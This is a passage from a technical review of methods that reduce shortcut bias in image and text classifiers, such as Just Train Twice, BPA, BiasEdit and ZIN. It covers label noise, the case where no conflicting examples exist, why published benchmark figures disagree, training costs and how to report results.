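Mislabeled examples harm the final model more than ordinary false alarms do. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" ends up in the error set with the real waterbirds on land. All of these images have a land background and the label "waterbird", but only some of them show a waterbird, so upweighting them heavily can teach the final model to associate land backgrounds with waterbirds, the reverse of the original bias.

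Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, add a filter to Just Train Twice. They take the features $x$ of each training example from the first model and compute the Mahalanobis distance to the mean $\mu_y$ of its labelled class,

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (x - \mu_y)},$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the class. This distance counts a deviation as large only if it is unusual for the class. Misclassified examples beyond a cut-off leave the error set and get no extra weight.

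The researchers tested the filter on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In both datasets, negation words are the shortcut.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% ± 3.5 | 83.0% | 75.5% ± 1.5 |
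| With outlier removal | 87.4% | 50.2% ± 2.8 | 83.0% | 77.3% ± 0.4 |

The filter improved performance on the worst group only on MultiNLI. Chen and colleagues also read 100 rejected and 100 retained examples from each dataset. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the rejected examples and one among the retained ones. On MultiNLI, they found ten among the rejected examples and four among the retained ones. The filter therefore finds some wrong labels, but at least three quarters of the rejected examples they read were labelled correctly. On FEVER, it mostly rejected examples labelled "supports", the class that contains the worst group, so it may have removed some of the examples that most needed extra weight.

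An outlier filter on the error set cannot help when the wrong labels are concentrated in a rare group. If annotators label 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds, a model that follows the background also predicts "landbird" for them, so those 22 images never enter the error set. The final model is then trained to classify such birds as landbirds. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, call this subgroup-concentrated noise and contrast it with symmetric noise, which affects all examples at the same rate.

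*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) presents a method for symmetric label noise that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples, then retrains the last layer. Jo and colleagues find that the method's gains shrink when the noise also affects the training of the underlying network. It performs even worse when the noise is concentrated in small groups, where an example's neighbours are likely to have wrong labels too.

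Their own method, POTER, does not use losses at all. It builds a reference set from validation images with group labels, giving conflicting groups a larger share. It then computes the cheapest way to move the training data onto this reference set, where the cost is the squared distance between features and only images with the same label can match. For each training image $i$, the solution includes a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Starting from equal weights, the training weight is

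$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird labelled "waterbird" can match only waterbirds in the reference set. It is usually far from all of them, so it gets little weight. Jo and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under both kinds of noise.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) has a similar result. Its reweighting gave almost no weight to mislabelled examples from rare groups, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of labels were wrong. Both methods handle label noise, but they need a clean validation set with group labels, so they are not fully unsupervised.

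### No conflicting examples

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a rule that classifies birds by background fits every training image. Its loss is close to zero under any example weights, so reweighting cannot raise that loss enough to favor another rule.

BiasEdit, from Seo and colleagues (led by a different Seo from the pseudo-attribute method BPA), creates the missing images by editing the existing ones:

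1. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, lists keywords for every training image.
2. For each class, the method discards the class name and keeps the keywords that make the class more likely than it is overall.
3. Among these, it picks the keyword with the highest mutual information with the class. With $Z$ for whether an image belongs to the class and $W$ for whether it has the keyword, this is $H(Z) - H(Z \mid W)$, the uncertainty about the class that the keyword removes.
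4. An image-editing model makes two new versions of each image. One changes the bias attribute, turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the class, turning her into an old woman.
5. An ordinary classifier trains on the original and edited images.

Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. A keyword that occurs in a single photograph of a young person passes step 2 but removes almost no uncertainty about the class. Without step 3, the method picked "snacks" for young faces and "brazil" for old ones. Without step 2, it picked "man" for both, because the absence of a man also suggests a young face. With both steps, it picked "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones.

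The training sets contained no conflicting images, and each model was chosen by its accuracy on equally biased validation data. The table gives each method's accuracy on conflicting and aligned test images.

| Method | Colored MNIST | bFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6% / 100.0% | 38.0% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 97.3% | 21.7% / 95.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 1.1% / 100.0% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 39.9% / 83.5% |
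| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 0.7% / 100.0% | 34.2% / 90.5% | 40.1% / 71.6% | 63.1% / 48.4% |
| BiasEdit | 91.3% / 96.6% | 62.5% / 98.9% | 59.0% / 96.9% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

BiasEnsemble is more accurate than BiasEdit on conflicting Waterbirds images, but only with worse-than-chance accuracy on aligned ones. BiasEdit keeps most of the accuracy on aligned images but misclassifies about 40% of the conflicting ones. All the photograph classifiers started from random weights, which probably lowered their accuracy.

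On bFFHQ, the average of the two accuracies was 80.7% with all the edited images and 80.3% with a random sample the size of the original training set, so the gain does not come from having more data. Generating new images from edited captions gave 62.0%, below the 68.6% of ordinary training. Editing an image preserves details, such as pose, that a caption leaves out.

On web photographs of doctors and nurses, where gender was the bias, the method raised accuracy on conflicting images from 44.0% to 53.1% and lowered it on aligned images from 92.4% to 88.3%.

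BiasEdit depends on choosing a keyword that doesn't describe the class itself. If every young person in the data is a woman, "woman" and "smooth skin" could be equally informative about youth, and editing the skin would remove evidence of age. Someone should therefore check the keywords before editing thousands of images.

### A class that is easier to learn than the bias

When the first model learns the class before the bias, the examples it gets wrong are mostly unusual, blurred or mislabelled. Seo and colleagues, who developed BPA, tested such a case on Waterbirds by making the background the class to predict and the bird the bias attribute.

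| Method | Bird as class, worst group | Background as class, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 73.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| BPA | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 80.8% | 85.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, Learning from Failure gained almost six points in the usual task and lost eleven in the swapped one, while BPA improved in both. BPA's clusters only require the features to contain some information about the bird, so the first model doesn't have to fail on conflicting images.

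When a class is hard to recognise, the error set also fills with ordinary difficult examples, as happened with Just Train Twice on MultiNLI. An error set much larger than any plausible number of exceptions to the bias is a warning sign of this. Clustering is the safer way to split such data, although it can pick up differences unrelated to any bias.

### Several biases

Suppose colour and background each match the class in 95% of the images, independently of each other, and the first model uses only colour. Its error set contains the 5% of images with an unusual colour, and 95% of those still have the usual background. The background is therefore equally predictive inside and outside the error set. Upweighting the error set by any factor leaves the background just as predictive, so the final model can switch from using colour to using background.

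BPA can place images with different combinations of attributes in different clusters. Seo and colleagues tested it on classifying blond hair in CelebA, with groups defined by gender alone or by gender and one of seven other attributes, such as heavy makeup. Averaged over these eight settings, accuracy across the groups was 80.3% for ordinary training, 83.5% for a version of Learning from Failure that retrains only the last layer, 90.8% for BPA and 87.8% for group DRO. BPA used the same model for all eight settings, while group DRO needed a new one for each. With groups defined by gender and makeup, group DRO's accuracy fell to 81.1%, perhaps because some of the eight groups in that setting are very small.

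This is a mild test. Ordinary training did about as well with two attributes as with gender alone, so the second attribute may not have been a strong shortcut. These figures are also averages over the groups, not worst-group accuracies.

In a stricter test of BiasEdit, Seo and colleagues selected CelebA images so that smiling was correlated with being both female and young. The two highest-ranked keywords for smiling faces were "female" and "young", and editing both attributes raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4%, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. However, someone still has to decide how many keywords to edit.

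### No bias to remove

A method for unknown biases will sometimes be run on data that have none, where it should not reduce accuracy. Seo and colleagues tested BPA on six CelebA attributes, including smiling and eyeglasses, for which the accuracy of ordinary training fell by less than five points when gender groups were counted equally. Mean worst-group accuracy was 81.0% for ordinary training, 84.1% for BPA and 83.9% for group DRO. Learning from Failure fell to 39.5%, but the version that retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network reached 82.3%, so unstable training contributed to the drop as much as the example weights did.

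These attributes have some bias. For high cheekbones, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 70.5%, which BPA raised to 78.6%. The experiment therefore shows that BPA is safe when a bias is weak, not that it is safe when there is none.

Ciranni and colleagues ran the two-step version of Diffusing DeBias on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no known bias. Test accuracy was 84.2%, against 83.3% for ordinary training. They suggest that the method may have helped the model learn the hardest examples. They report only one figure for each method, so the result is better evidence that the method does no harm than that it improves accuracy. By contrast, Just Train Twice lost accuracy on the bird-species dataset with no known bias.

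### What the data cannot decide

All these methods have to tell the intended feature from the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible from inputs and labels alone. Their example uses images with a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
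| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly this table. In the first, shape determines the label with 75% reliability, and colour is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 85% reliability, and shape is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are merged, nothing in the data distinguishes the two processes.

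Their theorem generalises the example. Whenever a dataset contains shortcut features, the same distribution of inputs and labels could have come from a different process in which at least one of those shortcuts is an intended feature. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two processes.

Lin and colleagues built both versions with coloured digits to test existing methods. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of examples.

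| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the intended feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, halves known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both cases, which worked in one and failed badly in the other. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which a single classifier works best in every environment. It succeeded in both cases because it was given which half each image came from and could use the feature whose link to the label stayed constant.

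The result means that every unsupervised debiasing method needs an assumption from outside the data, though these methods can still be useful. Lin and colleagues state the assumption behind error-based methods. The assumptions behind the other methods follow from how each one works.

| Approach | Extra assumption or information |
|---|---|
| Errors or losses of a first model, as in Just Train Twice and EIIL | The first model relies mainly on the shortcut |
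| Clusters of features, as in BPA | Clusters within a class reflect the shortcut more than natural variety |
| A comparison dataset, as in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* | The link between shortcut and label differs between the two datasets |
| Recorded context such as time or place, as in ZIN | This context helps separate environments in which the shortcut's link to the label differs |
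| Keywords, as in BiasEdit | The most informative keyword, apart from the class name, is not part of the class |
| Group labels for validation | A person has identified the shortcut |

Recorded context is often available at no extra cost, such as the date or location of a satellite image. ZIN uses it to divide the data into $K$ environments and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\omega}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \big].$$

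Here $\Phi$ computes the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ and $R_k$ are the losses on all the data and on environment $k$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The division $\rho$ is chosen to maximise the advantage of the separate classifiers over the shared one, and the features are chosen to minimise it. A feature whose link to the label changes between environments therefore increases the penalty.

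### Audits without bias labels

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in a trained classifier, using held-out images that have only class labels. They cut the images the model assigns to a class into patches and break the network's activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, such as sea or feathers. For each misclassified image, they then compute how the activations would have to change to reduce the loss.

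If the sea is a shortcut for waterbirds, this change should add the sea concept to waterbirds that the model missed and remove it from landbirds that it took for waterbirds. The bias score of a concept is

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}}{2},$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed images in which the concept switches on, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ the net share of false alarms in which it switches off. The researchers treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as biased.

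On Waterbirds, concepts above this threshold mostly showed background. Removing them from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% without retraining, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, although the concepts matched gender only weakly. They showed hair, lips and eye makeup, because gender is spread across the face and no single patch captures it.

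The audit also produces false positives. In digit classifiers trained on unbiased data, between one and two concepts passed the threshold on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit images. Removal also lowered worst-group accuracy in the biased digit classifiers. Vitry and colleagues add that the audit needs enough misclassified images. It is therefore better used to suggest shortcuts for a person to examine than to remove them automatically.

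The keyword search from BiasEdit can audit the data before any training. It found the same main keywords whether 0%, 1% or 5% of the images conflicted with the bias, so it does not depend on a model's errors. The two audits complement each other, since a keyword can be common in a class without the model using it.

Before choosing a debiasing method, it makes sense to run these checks:

1. List the keywords or recorded attributes most closely tied to each class, and decide which of them belong to its meaning. The data cannot settle this.
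2. Count the examples that lack the usual attribute. If there are none, collect or edit images instead of reweighting.
3. Train an ordinary model and read about 100 of its errors on the training data. If many labels are wrong, correct them before giving any example extra weight.
4. Run the gradient audit on held-out images. If neither audit finds a plausible shortcut, keep the ordinary model.
5. After debiasing, repeat the audit on the new model, in case it has switched to a second shortcut.

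## How the pipelines compare with simpler methods

When methods are ranked by accuracies taken from several papers, the ranking partly reflects differences in the papers' networks, dataset versions, validation labels and stopping rules. The method with the highest published accuracy therefore may not be the best choice for someone who has found a shortcut in their data.

### Why published figures disagree

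Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 86.7% in its own paper and 83.8% in the 2025 comparison by Ciranni and colleagues, who do not explain the difference. The difference is only about 19 images in the smallest test groups, but it affects the ranking. The end-to-end version of Diffusing DeBias leads Just Train Twice by 7.8 points using the lower figure and 4.9 points using the higher one.

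The gap is much larger for Learning from Failure on CelebA. Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% for blond hair, while Seo and colleagues report 34.2%, below the 41.0% of their ordinary model. Seo and colleagues blame the method's published code, which they say freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final classification layer. When they first trained an ordinary network for 100 epochs and then applied Learning from Failure to its last layer, accuracy rose to 58.0%. This version also freezes the feature extractor, so the problem was presumably the quality of the features rather than the freezing.

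Validation labels could explain the gap just as well. Liu and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose their settings. When they chose settings without those labels, their result for Learning from Failure was only 24.4%. Seo and colleagues also used a smaller network, a ResNet-18.

Papers disagree about which labels a method needs. Li and colleagues mark Just Train Twice's 86.7% as a result obtained without bias labels in training or validation, while *SAGE* correctly lists it among methods that use validation labels. For Just Train Twice without those labels, *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% and an average accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA. The version tuned with labels has the same 88.0% average. Tuning for average accuracy instead should have raised that average, so the 40.6% and the 88.0% probably come from different runs.

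The results of ordinary training also vary between papers. In Kumar's experiments, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.3%, and Kumar's method raised this to 80.8%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a higher figure, 85.5%, from ordinary training alone. It compares several methods under one protocol, as does *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which was led by a different Yang from the SPARE paper. The table compares five papers on Waterbirds.

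| Paper | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Difference | Selection of settings for Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | +14.1 | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Ciranni and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | +21.2 | Not stated |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | +0.1 | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 71.2% | +2.1 | Worst-class validation accuracy |
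| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 44.9% | 44.5% | −0.4 | Average validation accuracy |

The benefit of Just Train Twice on this one dataset therefore ranges from nothing to 21 points, depending on the paper.

Datasets with the same name can also differ. On MetaShift, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 64.6% in *SAGE* and 82.6% in *Change is Hard*. The test images in *SAGE* show a background that never occurs in training, while even the smallest group in *Change is Hard* has 196 training images. For CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues list 269,038 training comments and Yang and colleagues list 148,304.

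### Class balancing with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of debiasing methods comes from correcting unequal class sizes. Class reweighting draws training examples so that every class is equally common in a batch on average. Class subsampling discards examples before training until every class is the size of the smallest. Neither uses bias labels in training. The group versions of these methods balance the true groups instead of the classes.

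They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The last column of the table shows the mean when they chose by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean without validation group labels (arithmetic) |
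|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
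| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

On average, Just Train Twice scores 0.6 points higher than ordinary training and 2.1 points lower than class reweighting. Its only clear gain is on CivilComments, where class reweighting does equally well. This is consistent with its error set on that dataset, which is mostly toxic comments. When no group labels are available for validation, class reweighting leads Just Train Twice by 8.7 points.

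These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which for Just Train Twice on CelebA has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. In a significance test, the methods that don't use group labels in training performed similarly, except for class subsampling on CivilComments. Noise is also visible on MultiNLI, where class reweighting scores 0.4 points above ordinary training even though the three classes are already equal in size, so reweighting changes almost nothing.

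On CelebA, ordinary training reached 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments but 47.2% in Liu and colleagues'. Both teams used the same type of network and chose the settings with group labels, but Liu and colleagues tried only three pairs of learning rate and $\ell_2$ penalty, while Idrissi and colleagues searched over three learning rates, five penalties and seven batch sizes. The wider search improved ordinary training's result by 32.5 points, almost as much as Just Train Twice gained in its own paper.

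The equal budget of 50 combinations favours simple methods. On the image datasets, ordinary training has $3 \times 5 \times 7 = 105$ combinations, so the search covered up to 48% of them. Just Train Twice adds six values of $\lambda$ and three of $T$, which makes 1,890 combinations, so the search covered less than 3%. A larger search might improve Just Train Twice, but most practitioners have limited budgets too. Class reweighting can also be sensitive to its settings. On CivilComments, its five best combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

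Balancing falls short on MultiNLI, where group DRO is 8.4 points ahead of every other method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation is a mild shortcut in this dataset and affects only a small part of the data, so full balancing gives up too much to remove it.

Group subsampling did best on Waterbirds even though it leaves only 224 training images, 56 from each group. Without early stopping and strong penalties, it lost 1.5 points on average, while group reweighting lost 12. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the remaining data.

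### Twelve datasets without bias labels

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, chose the one with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set, and reran it with three random seeds. In the results below, no method used bias labels in training or validation, and methods that normally balance groups instead balanced classes.

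| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 13.7% | 52.9% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 61.0% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
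| Class-balanced last layer | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

Just Train Twice scores 0.2 points above ordinary training on average, but 1.5 points below it when the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert is excluded. It beats class resampling on only four of the 12 datasets and scores 4.2 points lower on average.

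Selecting models by worst-class accuracy may contribute to this result, since class balancing directly targets that measure. It is still a much better selection rule than average accuracy. On six of the datasets, using worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points compared with using the true worst group, while using average accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

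The two best methods in the table train an ordinary network and then a new last layer. Deep feature reweighting does especially well on Waterbirds, probably because of the balanced validation set. A separate experiment also suggests that the last layer matters. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing only the training of the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing only the training of the features lowered it by 0.3.

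The methods produced gains only on datasets with spurious correlations or unequal classes. No method helped much when an attribute was rare but not tied to a class, or when the test data contained attributes absent from training.

### Comparisons from 2026

The April 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender tests five methods on small synthetic and real image datasets whose validation data are as biased as their training data. Four need group labels: group DRO, deep feature reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two estimate the direction in feature space that corresponds to the bias attribute. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, and RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. Delzer and Bender ran all four with true group labels and again with labels from SpRAy, the tool that clusters heat maps.

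The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the classifier's decision, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently, but its teacher must be a human expert or an unbiased model, which is also a form of supervision. The study does not compare CFKD with Just Train Twice or class balancing. In the study, the validation data also had too few rare-group images for settings to be chosen reliably.

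*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all, and puts Just Train Twice in the validation-only category. However, its comparisons still mix protocols, because it uses published results where they exist and reruns methods with an equal tuning budget only where they don't.

Balancing is not a strong baseline for every task. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) studies spurious correlations in regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. In one of its comparisons, the error on the worst attribute group was 0.50 with ordinary training, 0.54 with resampling and 0.58 with reweighting.

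### Larger pretrained networks

Debiasing would be less necessary if larger pretrained networks no longer relied on backgrounds. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested whether they still do, using altered ImageNet photographs. They cut out the object, filled the hole, and pasted the object at one of three sizes onto either its own background or one from another image. The table gives accuracy for objects in the centre of the image. ViT-Base is a transformer pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

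| Object's share of the image | ResNet-50, own background | ViT-Base, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ViT-Base, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 63.7% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 46.4% |

ViT-Base is five to seven points better when the background matches the object, but no better when it does not. Its advantage on ordinary photographs may therefore come partly from making better use of the background. The pasted images look unnatural, which could lower all the accuracies, but this applies to both matching and mismatched backgrounds.

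ConvNeXt-Base, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best in a separate comparison of three networks, though it also lost accuracy on random backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues credit its data augmentation, but in their own test, a ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation did worse on objects in the corner of a random background at all three sizes.

They also found that existing debiasing methods gain little worst-group accuracy when the object's size and position vary. A stronger network can still help a pipeline find the groups, as it did for George on CelebA. But a new pipeline with a stronger network should not be compared with ordinary training on a weaker one.

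### What the pipelines cost

The table shows training time relative to one ordinary run, excluding any search for settings. The figures for automatic feature reweighting and Correct-N-Contrast, and the higher figure for Just Train Twice, come from Qiu and colleagues.

| Method | What has to be trained | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting | One network | 1 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | One network and a new last layer | 1.06 |
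| Just Train Twice | Two networks | 1.9 to 3 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Two networks, the second with contrastive pairs | 6.5 |
| Diffusing DeBias | An image generator, a biased classifier and the final network | About 14 hours for the generator alone on bFFHQ |
| SAGE | A fine-tuned image generator, a network on twice the data and a new last layer | About 2 for the network, plus fine-tuning and image generation |

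The two figures for Just Train Twice measure different things. Idrissi and colleagues compared the median time per epoch, which was 74 minutes for Just Train Twice and 39 minutes each for ordinary training and class reweighting. Qiu and colleagues compared complete runs with the chosen settings. The number of images SAGE generates also grows with the dataset, reaching about 163,000 on CelebA.

Tuning multiplies the training time. Idrissi and colleagues used 250 runs to tune each method on each dataset. In the time it takes to try 50 combinations of settings for Just Train Twice, one can try about 95 for class reweighting. So it makes sense to start with class reweighting and a class-balanced last layer, and to adopt a method that trains a second network or an image generator only if it clearly beats both after equal tuning.

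### How to report a result

A reader can compare a new result with others if the paper includes the following:

1. **The data and network.** Give the number of training, validation and test examples in each group, the architecture and the pretraining data.
2. **All uses of bias labels.** List training, choice of settings and early stopping separately. A single "unsupervised" column hides the difference between 81.1% and 40.6% for Just Train Twice on CelebA.
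3. **The search.** State the range of each setting, the number of combinations tried and the selection rule.
4. **Baselines from the same search.** Rerun ordinary training and class reweighting with the same network and budget, and mark any figures copied from other papers.
5. **Variation between runs.** Report the mean and standard deviation over several seeds, at the selected epoch and at the last one.
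6. **More than the worst group.** Include the accuracy of each group and the precision of each class. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. A model that recognises more blond men may also label more dark-haired people as blond.
7. **Total computing time.** Include the search and any image generation.

Idrissi and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They chose the settings and stopping epoch from 50 combinations by worst-group validation accuracy. Over five runs, Just Train Twice reached 85.6% ± 0.2 worst-group accuracy. With the same search, ordinary training reached 85.5% ± 1.0 and class reweighting 86.1% ± 0.7.
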